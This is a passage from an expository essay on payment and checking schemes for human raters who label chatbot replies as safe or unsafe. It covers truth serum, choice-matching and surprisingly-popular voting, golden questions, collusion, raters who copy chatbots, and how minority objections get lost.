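Suppose the second rater forecasts 10%. If the first rater answers "unsafe", the prediction becomes 20%, which earns 0.36 if the third rater answers "unsafe" and 0.96 otherwise. If the first rater answers "safe", the prediction becomes 0%, which earns 0 if the third rater answers "unsafe" and 1 otherwise. The first rater therefore has a higher expected score from answering "unsafe" if they think the third rater is more than 10% likely to do the same. Someone who has noticed the wrong dose should think so, even after learning that the second rater noticed nothing.

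Total scores always lie between 0 and 2, so raters never owe money, and a forecast of 0% or 100% can't bring an unlimited penalty. In the three-rater example, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.79 and the false one 0.66. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the approach to questions with more than two possible answers, such as choosing from a list of hazards.

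### Choice-matching

*Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule that is easier to explain. Each rater earns a weighted average of their own forecast score and the average forecast score of the other raters who chose the same answer. Raters therefore want to choose the answer whose other supporters forecast best.

In the dosing example, the raters who answered "unsafe" forecast much better than the others, so a rater who considered the reply safe would have scored higher by also answering "unsafe". But that rater has no reason to expect this. If 10% were the right forecast, as the rater believes, the "unsafe" group's forecast of 35% would lose about 0.17 points, and joining that group would be a mistake. Raters therefore expect to score best by giving the same answer as people who share their view, as long as people who agree make roughly similar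 forecasts and people who disagree make different ones.

Most raters can skip the forecast, because the developer pays them according to the forecasts of others who gave the same answer. The developer needs forecasts from only a few of the raters who gave each answer, which could remove most of the extra work on long safety jobs.

A rater earns no bonus if any of the possible answers goes unchosen by the other raters. Cvitanić and colleagues include this condition so that raters cannot all profit by giving the same answer. It fits poorly with safety labeling, where most items are harmless. If five raters all correctly call a soup recipe safe, none of them gets a bonus. If raters had to choose among a dozen hazards, a panel of five could never earn a bonus.

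### Claiming to know things that don't exist

An experiment that compares a truth serum group with an ordinary group may change three things at once: how people earn money, whether they are told that honest answers earn more, and whether they predict other people's answers, which may make them think harder about the question. A developer would want to know which of these matters before using the rule, because the announcement and the prediction question can both be used without the scores.

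Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognized from science, the arts and other fields. A third of the items were invented, so claims to know them were false. Some participants earned an extra 10 cents in the first experiment, and 25 cents in the second, for every item they claimed to recognize. Participants in every group made forecasts, so forecasting alone can't explain the differences between groups in the following table.

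| Group | Experiment 1: real items recognized | Experiment 1: invented items "recognized" | Experiment 2: real items recognized | Experiment 2: invented items "recognized" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Ordinary payment, plus money per item | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum, plus money per item | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

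These effects are large, especially among people with a reason to exaggerate. In Experiment 1, 133 people either heard that an MIT professor's method would reward honesty or were simply asked to be honest. The top third of scorers in the truth serum groups got $25, while a third of people in the other groups got it at random. Nobody saw a score until the end, so the formula could have influenced answers only through what people had heard about it.

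After every item in Experiment 2, the 117 participating students saw what each answer had earned. In the truth serum group that was also paid for each item, claims to recognize invented items fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items. These students had heard from the start that honesty would pay, so the decline suggests that they learned from their earnings.

In Experiment 3, Weaver and Prelec dropped the announcement, the request for honesty and the forecasts. After each item, the 27 participants saw only what they had earned, based on scores from Experiment 2. They too claimed fewer invented items as they went on, which is the best evidence here that the payments can work by themselves. Overall, they claimed 19% of invented items, compared with 24% for the ordinary group and 13% for the truth serum group in Experiment 2. But the group was small and had no randomly assigned comparison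 group, and raters would need similarly quick feedback to learn this way.

Some participants were sincerely mistaken, like the 70 raters who miss the wrong dose, and the rule didn't correct them. In the truth serum group of Experiment 2, 54% claimed to know "interjunction", a nonexistent language term that they had probably confused with "interjection".

The first experiment also shows that the rule can reward dishonest answers when other raters are dishonest. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had been paid per item, although these scores didn't affect their pay. Claiming to recognize an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, compared with +0.08 for denying it, because exaggeration was common in this group and participants had underestimated how common.

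Total scores over many items may still help identify unreliable participants. In the truth serum group of Experiment 2, total scores correlated at −0.60 with the share of invented items that a person claimed to know. Three people had totals between 4.1 and 6.9, while everyone else scored at least 9.4. One of the three claimed to know an obscure brand of rum but not Jim Beam.

### Donations, misconduct and coin flips

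People often say they would give more than they do. In a later experiment by Weaver and Prelec, which Lehmann summarizes, participants donated 44% of their earnings when the money was real. Those who answered hypothetically said they would donate 77%, or 47% with the truth serum. Lehmann also describes an experiment by Barrage and Lee in which 40% of students voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one and 66% for a hypothetical one with the truth serum. Warning students about the tendency to overstate their generosity worked as well as the truth serum, so announcing the truth serum could plausibly explain both results.

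Prelec and two other researchers used the method in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Incentives for honesty led to more admissions, and the effect was larger for practices that respondents considered less defensible. One would expect this if people had been hiding their worst behavior, but nobody could check the answers. The researchers also told the psychologists that honesty would be rewarded, so the announcement alone might have made them more candid.

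In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) had online participants flip coins and roll dice and report the results. Participants earned more for reporting heads and high numbers, which tempted them to lie. One group was told that an algorithm developed at MIT could detect truth-telling and that the top third of scorers would receive 50 cents. A second group was told the same and also saw their scores during the task, while a control group got neither the announcement nor the scores. The announcement reduced exaggeration, and seeing the scores had little additional effect.

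The truth serum's formula can hardly explain this result. Everyone knows that a fair coin lands heads half the time, so people learn nothing about others' flips from their own. Without a link between the two, the theorem gives participants no reason to report honestly. As Lehmann points out, they didn't have a reason to flip the coin either. Most of the improvement probably came from participants' belief that an algorithm could catch lies.

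### Two registered reports

Two registered reports have tested the truth serum, and neither found the benefit it predicted. In a registered report, a journal or review body approves the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers collect data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a discovery.

In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) tried to separate the effects of payment, forecasting and the full method. They randomly assigned 706 people in the United Kingdom to four groups, all of which rated their agreement with seven statements on topics such as torture and free choice. The first group received ordinary pay. The second could also win a £1 bonus for "quality" answers, with no mention of honesty. The third received ordinary pay but made a forecast alongside each answer. The fourth got the full truth serum, which combined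 forecasts, the announcement and a £1 bonus for the top third of scorers. The first two groups also made forecasts, but only after giving all their answers, so that every group did the same amount of work.

The truth serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the ordinary group's on any of the seven statements, although one difference was just short of the significance threshold. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found differences on four of the same seven. The main test treated the ordinary group's answers as an exact benchmark, which exaggerates chance differences, so the null result is more convincing. Comparisons among the other groups produced a few significant differences, including one between forecasting alone and ordinary pay, but none remained significant in a test that allowed for chance variation in both groups.

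The payment, the announcement and the forecasting had no clear effect in this study, alone or combined. Schoenegger and Verheyen caution that they could have missed small effects. People also have little reason to lie about whether they believe in determinism, so a truth serum has little dishonesty to correct.

*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) used more sensitive questions. Its 877 participants rated ten statements about inequality, men's disadvantages and older people, such as that some groups are simply inferior to others. The researchers assumed that many people would be reluctant to admit agreement, so a working truth serum should increase it. But agreement was lower in the two truth serum groups, which averaged about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, than in the ordinary group, which averaged 25.0. Paying one of the truth serum groups half its bonus midway, to show that the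 money was real, made no significant difference.

All three groups made forecasts with each question, so forecasting can't have caused the drop. The announcement or the bonus could have, and the announcement seems more likely because most participants had no way to learn how their answers affected their scores. Neville and Williams suggest that people who knew researchers would scrutinize their answers may have tried to look better. It's also possible that the truth serum made people more honest and that, on reflection, they disagreed with some of these statements. Without a separate measure of what participants believed, we can't tell which happened.

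The study appeared two months after Lehmann's review, which had concluded that telling people honest answers are rewarded robustly improves accuracy. Both findings can hold if such announcements help mainly when people have an obvious reason to lie, such as a few extra cents for claiming a coin landed heads. Safety raters often have no financial reason to prefer either label, but a strong sense of what the developer wants to hear. If telling them that an algorithm is checking their honesty makes them more eager to please, they may label more items "unsafe" without believing it.

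## Do forecasts deter lazy and strategic rating?

The truth serum gives raters a reason to report the judgment they have formed, but a rater who clicks without reading hasn't formed one. Dasgupta and Ghosh pointed out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) that earlier payment rules suit people who already have an opinion, such as someone who has bought a product. Paid raters form a judgment only because the job requires it, so a developer has to reward effort as well as honesty.

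Bad rating takes at least four forms. Some raters click at random to get through the queue. Others save effort by always giving the most common answer, which in safety work is "safe". When pay depends on agreement, raters may coordinate on one answer, even without talking to each other. Some raters read every item carefully but misreport their judgment because they want the trained model to behave differently.

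### Fourteen incentive schemes

The most direct evidence on effort comes from Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*. They recruited 2,159 online workers for a content analysis task, which 2,055 completed under one of 14 incentive schemes or in a control group. Workers in the truth serum group, who read about the incentive and forecast other workers' answers, got an average of 2.55 of five questions right, compared with 2.08 in the control group. Penalties for disagreeing with other workers did about as well as the truth serum, at 2.54, while most other schemes had weak effects.

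The truth serum's formula can't explain the improvement, because the researchers never used it to score answers and paid everyone the maximum. The result also can't show whether forecasting helps by itself, because no group made forecasts without also reading the incentive text. Shaw and colleagues suggest that workers became more engaged because the instructions confused them and required extra thought. If so, the effect might fade over a job with hundreds of items.

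The result for penalties supports the same conclusion. If two nearly opposite incentives, one discouraging unusual answers and one encouraging them, improved accuracy equally, workers were probably responding to the prospect of being compared with their peers rather than to the details of the payment rule. Even in the best groups, workers got only about half the questions right.

### What does always clicking "safe" cost?

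A developer who really did pay by the truth serum would still give raters little reason to look for rare hazards. Suppose 5% of items resemble the dosing example, the rest are plainly harmless, and each score point pays 10 cents. A rater who would notice the wrong dose expects to lose about 1.03 points by answering "safe". On the harmless items, "safe" is the honest answer anyway. Always answering "safe" therefore costs this rater

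0.05 × 1.03 × 10 cents = about half a cent per item.

Raters lose little by forecasting lazily. A rater who enters 3% "unsafe" for every item loses 0.46 points on a dosing item, or about a quarter of a cent when averaged over the whole job. If careful reading takes two minutes and the rater values their time at $15 an hour, reading costs 50 cents per item. The developer would have to pay almost $10 per point to make reading worthwhile, and an honest rater who missed the wrong dose would then lose about $3 on that item. The incentive is weaker for raters who may read the reply and miss the danger. If they have a 30% chance of spotting it, reading earns them only about 0.15 cents per item.

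Lazy raters can also affect the surprisingly popular method, depending on what they forecast. Raters who always answer "safe" and forecast 1% "unsafe" lower both the share of "unsafe" votes and the average forecast of that share. They would have to make up more than 90% of a large crowd before the method mislabeled the dangerous dose as safe.

Random clicking can do much more damage. Suppose 10% of careful raters call a harmless reply unsafe, with the same forecasts as before (35% from those raters and 10% from the rest). The average forecast is 12.5%, so the method correctly labels the reply "safe". Now add raters who choose an answer by coin flip but always forecast a plausible 10%. Once they make up about 6% of all raters, "unsafe" gets more votes than forecast and the label changes to "unsafe". If they forecast 50% instead, they would never change the label, because their forecasts would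 match their votes. A developer who uses forecasts to correct votes therefore still needs a way to find careless raters.

### Planted questions and repeated items

A developer can increase the penalty for lazy rating by planting items with known answers. If one item in 50 is a planted hazard and a rater is fined a dollar for missing it, a rater who always answers "safe" loses an average of two cents per item, four times the loss from the truth serum answer score.

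Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that planted questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. For preference labels, they suggest using the pairs about which a reward model is most confident. They tested a reward model on six datasets. In most of the datasets, among the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, its choice matched the human preference more than 90% of the time.

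They then compared these realistic questions with obvious checks, such as "Please select the first option", in an experiment with 90 raters. Raters who passed every check were more accurate on the remaining items than those who failed at least one, and the gap was larger when the checks were realistic questions. This shows that realistic questions are better at identifying good raters, but not that they make anyone work harder.

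In safety work, the most certain items are often too easy to expose a rater who skims. That rater will recognize instructions for building a bomb but miss a wrong dose, so experts should write some hard questions too. The developer also needs to include enough hazardous items. If 5% of ordinary items are hazardous, a random selection of 20 will contain none 36% of the time, and a rater who always clicks "safe" would then get a perfect score.

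Raters may also adjust their effort to the test. If the pass mark is fixed and a diligent rater would easily exceed it, adding questions makes failure less likely, so the rater can work a little less hard and still collect the bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that longer tests therefore improve the payment scheme much more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. Dasgupta and Ghosh are more pessimistic and consider random checks very wasteful at the scale needed to create the right incentives.

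Disagreement about preferences makes checking harder, because an expert and a careful rater can honestly prefer different replies. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues estimate that an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 of a rater's labels on three of four preference datasets to assess the rater reliably. They propose showing raters some items twice instead. If a rater reads a share h of items carefully and guesses on the rest, and even careful reading ends in a guess with probability d, the two answers match with probability

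1/2 + h × (1 − d)/2.

When d is 10%, a rater who reads 95% of items carefully gives matching answers 93% of the time, compared with 86% for one who reads 80% carefully. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take roughly 220 repeated items, so this method also requires a lot of extra rating. It works only against random clicking, as the following hypothetical example shows. In the example, 5% of items are hazardous, careful raters judge any item correctly 97% of the time, and half of the planted questions are hazards.

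| Rater | Agrees with a careful rater | Repeats own answer | Correct on planted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Always answers "safe" | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rater who always answers "safe" matches other people's answers almost as well as a careful rater does, and matches their own earlier answers better. Only the planted questions show that this rater isn't judging carefully.

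Agreement among raters could also hide errors that working conditions cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet.

### Claiming to have the same candy

Raters can also defeat a payment rule together. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 1,988 online workers played 861 games about Halloween. In each round, players secretly received M&M's or gummy bears from a house whose type they didn't know. M&M's made up 20% of the candy at one type of house and 70% at the other. Players then told a clown which candy they had, and in four of the five versions of the game, the clown paid them according to how their claims compared with other players' claims.

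The payments made honesty an equilibrium, but players could earn more by all lying in the same way. In the first version, honest players would earn $0.91 per round on average, but if they all always claimed M&M's, they would each earn $1.50. By the last round, players in about 46% of games had settled on claiming M&M's.

| Payment rule | Games that ended with a fixed pattern of claims | Games that ended with everyone honest |
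|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, most of all for M&M's | about 46% (all M&M's) | 5% |
| Matching pays equally for both candies | 36% (all gummy bears) | under 4% |
| Four players, three matching claims pay best | under 5% (three against one) | none |
| Four players, all matching pays very little | under 2% (all M&M's) | none |

The last two rules mostly kept players from settling on a fixed pattern, but didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half of players used a nearly random strategy. By contrast, when Gao and colleagues paid people playing alone a flat $0.90 per round, two thirds were honest throughout. Complicated incentives seem to have prompted people to look for a strategy when they would otherwise have told the truth.

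This is a warning about peer-based pay in general, but the game differs from a rating job. Players saw a summary of the others' claims after each round, which helped them coordinate. The instructions also said that false claims were acceptable, and players made no forecasts. On the other hand, honesty took no effort, since players could see their candy. Raters have to read to answer honestly, so a fixed answer also saves them time. Gao and colleagues think peer-based pay may suit tasks where honest answers take much more effort than strategic ones, since people may not make that effort for flat pay.

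Peer prediction methods pay people by comparing their answers with those of others. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the equilibrium that pays best under these methods.

The truth serum is better protected, because a group gains nothing by agreeing on an answer that everyone also forecasts. If all raters answer "safe" and forecast 1% "unsafe", each rater's total score is zero. But honest raters' scores also sum to zero when the forecast constant is 1, so a group that stops reading earns the same total for less work. Halving the constant gives honest groups an advantage, but in the dosing example that advantage averages only about 0.05 points per rater, or half a cent.

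Witkowski and Parkes's version for small groups is more vulnerable. If all three raters answer "safe" and forecast 0% "unsafe", each gets the maximum score of 2 without reading anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh identified this weakness and proposed a rule that avoids it.

### Comparing answers across items

Their solution is to subtract the agreement that two raters would reach without looking at the item. Let u and v be the shares of "unsafe" answers that the two raters gave on other items. For each item, the first rater earns

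A − [u × v + (1 − u) × (1 − v)],

where A is 1 if their answers match and 0 if not. If both always answer "safe", they agree every time, but the formula expects them to, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Coin flippers also average zero. Two careful raters who flag the same 5% of items average 1 − 0.905, or 0.095 points per item.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is an equilibrium under their payment rule and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. The rule requires no forecasts and works with only a few raters per item. But they assume that every item has a correct answer and that careful raters find it at least half the time, which is not true of the dosing example.

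Even so, the rule can reward an informed minority. Suppose a nurse flags every dangerous reply (5% of the items), while each of the other raters flags a dangerous reply 30% of the time, and nobody flags a harmless one. The nurse averages 0.029 points per item, more than three times as much as the others. The nurse scores well even though most raters disagree about any given dangerous reply, because each of them flags 30% of the dangerous replies but only 1.5% of all replies. In effect, the raters' answers to other items replace the forecasts used in the truth serum.

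This rule, too, gives raters little incentive to read carefully when hazards are rare. At 10 cents per point, the two careful raters earn only about one cent more per item than raters who never read. The rule also rewards shared shortcuts as well as careful reading. If two raters flag every reply that mentions medicine, they agree more often on the same item than on different ones, so they earn money without checking any doses.

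### Raters who ask a chatbot

Using a chatbot is a far better shortcut for raters. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model, most often because of the writing style or unusually fast work. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

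AI developers face the problem too. Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses thousands of contractors to improve its models, and that several lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that the agencies managing these contractors audit them for such shortcuts.

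A click on "safe" has no writing style that could show a rater copied a language model, so a developer has to look for patterns across many labels. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that compares answers across items. The developer has a language model label the items, then groups them by that label. Within each group, raters gain points when they give the same label to the same item and lose points when they give the same label to different items. Two raters who copy the model match about equally often in both comparisons, so their scores should be close to zero. Two raters who both notice a wrong dose that the model missed will agree on that item more than they would by chance, which raises their scores.

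The researchers tested this on 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 preference comparisons, replacing some of the real raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured the probability that a real rater scored higher than a cheater, where 0.5 is chance. On preference labels, the new method reached 0.85 and the best alternative 0.70. On toxicity labels, it reached 0.91, but a method that ignored the language model's answers already reached 0.89. Using the language model's answers therefore helped much more with preferences than with toxicity.

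Ordinary agreement checks can favor raters who copy a model's labels. In the preference data, GPT-4's labels were initially more informative about a human rater's labels than one expert's labels were about another's. The new method corrects for this only if the developer chooses a model similar to the one raters are using. Even with the same model, some correlation remained. The method also can't reliably catch raters who form their own judgment and then blend it with the model's.

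The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small models, all far weaker than today's. As models get better at predicting careful human judgments, honest raters will have less to add to the model's answer, and their scores will look more like those of cheaters. Planted questions may fail for a similar reason, since a chatbot will probably answer correctly if a question is easy for a reward model.

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether forecasts expose raters who use chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't use forecasts. There is reason to doubt that forecasts would expose these raters, because someone who pastes a conversation into a chatbot can ask it for a percentage as well as a label. *From Fallback to Frontline* already uses language models to estimate a group's reactions. If the chatbot forecasts well, a bonus for accurate forecasts would reward raters for using it.

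A model can influence even honest raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labeled items for subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident and shifted their labels toward the model's distribution of answers. If a developer shows raters a model's verdict before asking for theirs, their labels may repeat the model's opinion.

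### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters may care more about how the finished chatbot behaves than about their bonus. A rater who considers a set of replies safe might still label them unsafe to make the chatbot stricter. In the dosing example, a rater who saw no danger expected to lose 0.16 points by answering "unsafe", or 1.6 cents at 10 cents per point. Misreporting on 200 similar items would cost only $3.20 on average, which an activist or a competitor might be willing to pay.

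Forecasts give such raters a second way to influence the result. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 raters call a harmless reply unsafe, and the average forecast is 12.5%. If those ten enter 1% instead of their honest 35%, the average forecast falls to 9.1%. The 10% vote now exceeds the forecast, so "unsafe" becomes surprisingly popular without anyone changing their vote. If the truth serum sets their pay, each of the ten expects to lose about 10 cents. A developer could limit this by using the median forecast, which would be 10% either way. But the vote would then tie with the forecast, so one more "unsafe" vote would flag the reply.

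In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem without payments. In their model, each rater wants the trained system to serve their own preferences and may label dishonestly to achieve this. The researchers show that in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the rater claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about, including the rater, because this shifts the system's behavior on other features in the rater's favor.

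They also prove that a training method that never gives any of k raters a reason to misreport achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or one fifth with five raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can be terrible for voters whose preferences it ignores.

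Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately safe from manipulation. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. To see why a median helps, suppose five raters want a chatbot's caution set at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If the last rater claims to want 5, the average rises from 0.46 to 1.28, but the median stays at 0.4.

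The guarantee requires plenty of varied data from each rater, and it assumes the system can adjust each feature independently. That assumption may be unrealistic if, for example, making a chatbot more cautious also makes it less helpful. The median also ignores how strongly the fifth rater feels, even if that rater is sincere.

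## Do these methods bring minority concerns to light?

When eight raters out of 100 object to a chatbot's reply, they may know something the others don't, belong to a group the reply hurts, or be wrong. A developer should usually side with an informed minority over the majority, but not with a mistaken one. The right decision is less clear when the objectors are the people the reply hurts, but the developer can't decide fairly without knowing about their objection. Votes alone don't distinguish these three cases, and forecasts distinguish them less reliably than the dosing example suggests.

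### Informed, affected and mistaken minorities

The table compares four cases, using invented numbers. The wrong dose and the false vaccine rumor appeared earlier. In the other two, 8% of raters share a disability and call a joke about it unsafe because they find it degrading. These two cases differ only in whether the remaining raters realize that anyone would mind the joke. The last column shows the score the truth serum gives an "unsafe" answer, excluding the separate score for the forecast.

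| Who objects | "Unsafe" votes | Objectors' forecast | Others' forecast | Average forecast | Surprisingly popular answer | Truth serum score for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who notice the wrong dose | 30% | 35% | 10% | 17.5% | unsafe | +0.72 |
| Disabled raters, others unaware | 8% | 15% | 2% | 3.0% | unsafe | +1.23 |
| Disabled raters, others aware | 8% | 15% | 10% | 10.4% | safe | −0.26 |
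| Raters who believe the vaccine rumor | 8% | 20% | 3% | 4.4% | unsafe | +0.83 |

Replacing votes with forecasts does little to bring any minority's concerns to light. Most forecasts come from people who don't object, so the average is mainly the majority's guess about the minority. If the majority is unaware of the problem with the joke, the average forecast is 3% when 8% of raters object. If the majority is aware of it, the forecast is fairly accurate, but a developer who then uses a 50% threshold to label the joke "safe" or "unsafe" still discards the objection.

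The surprisingly popular method catches the wrong dose, but it also labels good vaccine advice as harmful. Whether it flags the joke depends on how many "unsafe" votes the majority expects. If the other raters don't realize that anyone would mind, "unsafe" gets more votes than they forecast, and the method flags the joke. If they forecast 10%, the same eight votes are no longer surprising, and the joke passes. The better the majority understands that a joke hurts disabled people, the less likely the method is to flag it. This is a serious defect in a tool for protecting affected minorities, because their concerns are often well known and still outvoted.

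The truth serum has the same weakness because it rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Raters who believe the vaccine rumor score higher than those who notice the wrong dose. Disabled raters gain 1.23 points or lose 0.26 for the same honest answer. Even if the rewards encourage all eight to speak up, a majority vote will still discard their answers.

Siding with whichever group better forecasts the crowd's votes works well in the two factual cases. It labels the wrong dose "unsafe" and the vaccine advice "safe", because the rumor's believers miss the actual vote by 12 points and everyone else misses it by five. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of rule finds the correct answer in large groups if people who answer correctly also tend to forecast better. But there is no reason to expect people hurt by a joke to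 be better at forecasting other raters' votes. In both versions of the joke, the other raters forecast slightly better, so the rule sides with them over those who object.

### A valid warning that the method rejects

The surprisingly popular method works best when objectors know they are outnumbered, but people who know something often assume others know it too.

Suppose a chatbot recommends cleaning a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, which gives off toxic chlorine gas. Thirty of 100 raters know this and answer "unsafe". They consider it common knowledge, so they forecast that 70% of raters will agree. The other 70 see an ordinary cleaning tip and forecast 20%. The average forecast is

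0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 20% = 35%.

Only 30% of raters voted "unsafe", so the method labels the mixture safe. With these forecasts, "unsafe" would need more than 40% of the votes to win, compared with 13.3% in the dosing example. If the other raters still forecast 20%, the 30 objectors would win only if they forecast less than about 53%.

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that swallowed chewing gum will pass through a child's body normally. Thirty raters believe the myth that gum stays in the stomach for years, so they answer "unsafe" and forecast 70% "unsafe" votes. The other 70 raters forecast 20%. These numbers match the bleach example, but here "safe" is correct, so no rule that uses only these votes and forecasts can get both replies right. The method's proof rules out such a pair by assuming that raters know how the votes would split if the reply were dangerous. In the bleach example, the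 raters who know about chlorine gas are badly wrong about that split.

The truth serum also gives the 30 raters who know about the gas lower scores than the others. Their answer scores +0.03, while "safe" scores +0.16. When forecast scores are included, each of the 30 loses about 0.31 points overall and each of the others gains 0.13.

Raters who see these scores might conclude that objecting hurts their score. They would have done 0.13 points better by answering "safe", but 0.34 points better by keeping their answer and forecasting 30%. If all 30 learned to do that, the average forecast would fall to 23% and the method would correctly flag the bleach. But people who believe the chewing gum myth could also learn to forecast better, and then the method would flag the harmless advice too.

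### What happens when disagreement costs something

Evidence from X's Community Notes suggests that some people adapt by conforming. Volunteers write notes adding context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In September 2022, the platform began basing contributors' right to write notes on how well their past ratings matched the final verdicts. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, estimated each rater's general viewpoint from their ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the center. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note fitted their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

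The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, and the timing is consistent with that. But the study had no comparison group unaffected by the new policy, and Elon Musk took over the company that October, which could also have changed who took part and how they behaved. Prelec designed the truth serum to avoid rewarding agreement, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. Still, raters who regularly earn less after objecting may start to conform under either formula.

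Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by their consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the note, the rater's usual leniency and the rater's viewpoint, and measures how far the actual rating falls from that prediction. Each rater's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of these prediction errors, so a rater whose errors are typically half as large as another's gets four times the weight. Raters can therefore consistently disagree with the majority without losing influence, even if they are mistaken. In the Community Notes data, this approach predicted ratings better than the platform's own.

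### When raters expect others to be offended

The Google image ratings suggest that raters may overestimate by about a third how harmful others find content. If raters made the same mistake when forecasting votes, the surprisingly popular method would remove warnings.

If everyone in the dosing example forecast a third more "unsafe" votes, the objectors would forecast 47% and the others 13%. The average forecast would rise from 17.5% to 23.3%, which is still below the actual 30%, so "unsafe" would still win. But the share of votes needed for "unsafe" to win would rise from 13.3% to 20%, so a danger noticed by only 15% of raters would no longer be labeled "unsafe".

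The error can even overturn a correct majority. Suppose 60% of raters correctly call a reply unsafe and forecast that 75% of all raters will do the same, while the other 40% forecast that 50% will. The average forecast is 65%, five points above the actual vote, so the method changes the majority's label from "unsafe" to "safe".

A considerate majority can do the most to keep these methods from revealing minority concerns. In the Google study, men and White raters raised their scores for others more than women and Black raters did. If the same concern for others led them to make higher forecasts, those people's votes would have to exceed a higher threshold.

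Subtracting the average overestimate from every forecast could backfire. If raters overestimate offense at sexual images but underestimate how many people will notice a medical error, applying the same correction to both would produce false alarms about medicine.

### What a percentage leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the whole population's ratings can show only that people disagree, not who objects or why. DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, contains an example. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user returned. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44% of White raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 59% of Asian, 70% of Latine and 71% of Black raters.

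About 61% of the raters in these four groups objected. A rater who predicted 61% would have been right, but the developer would not have learned from that forecast about the 27-point gap between White and Black raters. The overall percentage also depends on who is in the pool. With four White raters for every Black rater, it would be about 49%, and a majority vote would pass the reply.

People who agree on a label can have different reasons for it. The trust and safety experts who also labeled the DICES conversations cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, about twice as often as the crowd did (24.6% vs. 11.6%), while the crowd was more likely to cite harmful advice. Developers need to know the reason to fix the chatbot, and a forecast of "30% unsafe" doesn't include it. Asking the raters who object to briefly explain why would be more useful for this than asking all raters for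 a forecast.

When raters disagree about values, even complete information may not settle the label. Suppose 30% of raters belong to a religion and find a cartoon of a sacred figure degrading, while the other 70% think that blocking it would be censorship. Even if everyone knows these percentages and answers honestly, the developer still has to decide whose standard to apply. Hosseini and colleagues distinguish votes meant to uncover a hidden truth, which is the purpose of the surprisingly popular method, from votes that express preferences. Researchers who study preferences usually look for the decision that brings the greatest total benefit. If blocking the cartoon spares each believer five units of distress and causes everyone else one unit of annoyance, it prevents 150 units of distress and causes 70 units of annoyance per 100 raters, so blocking wins. But a yes-or-no vote doesn't measure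 how strongly people feel, and people may reasonably refuse to trade distress against free expression at all.

A vote rule can also require support from people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does. Its model treats a rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's leniency, the note's general helpfulness, and the product of the rater's and note's viewpoints. The platform shows a note only if its general helpfulness reaches 0.4. When only one side likes a note, the model attributes much of that support to viewpoint, and the note may never appear. This rule protects readers from partisan notes, but in safety labeling it could remove a concern that only the affected group shares.

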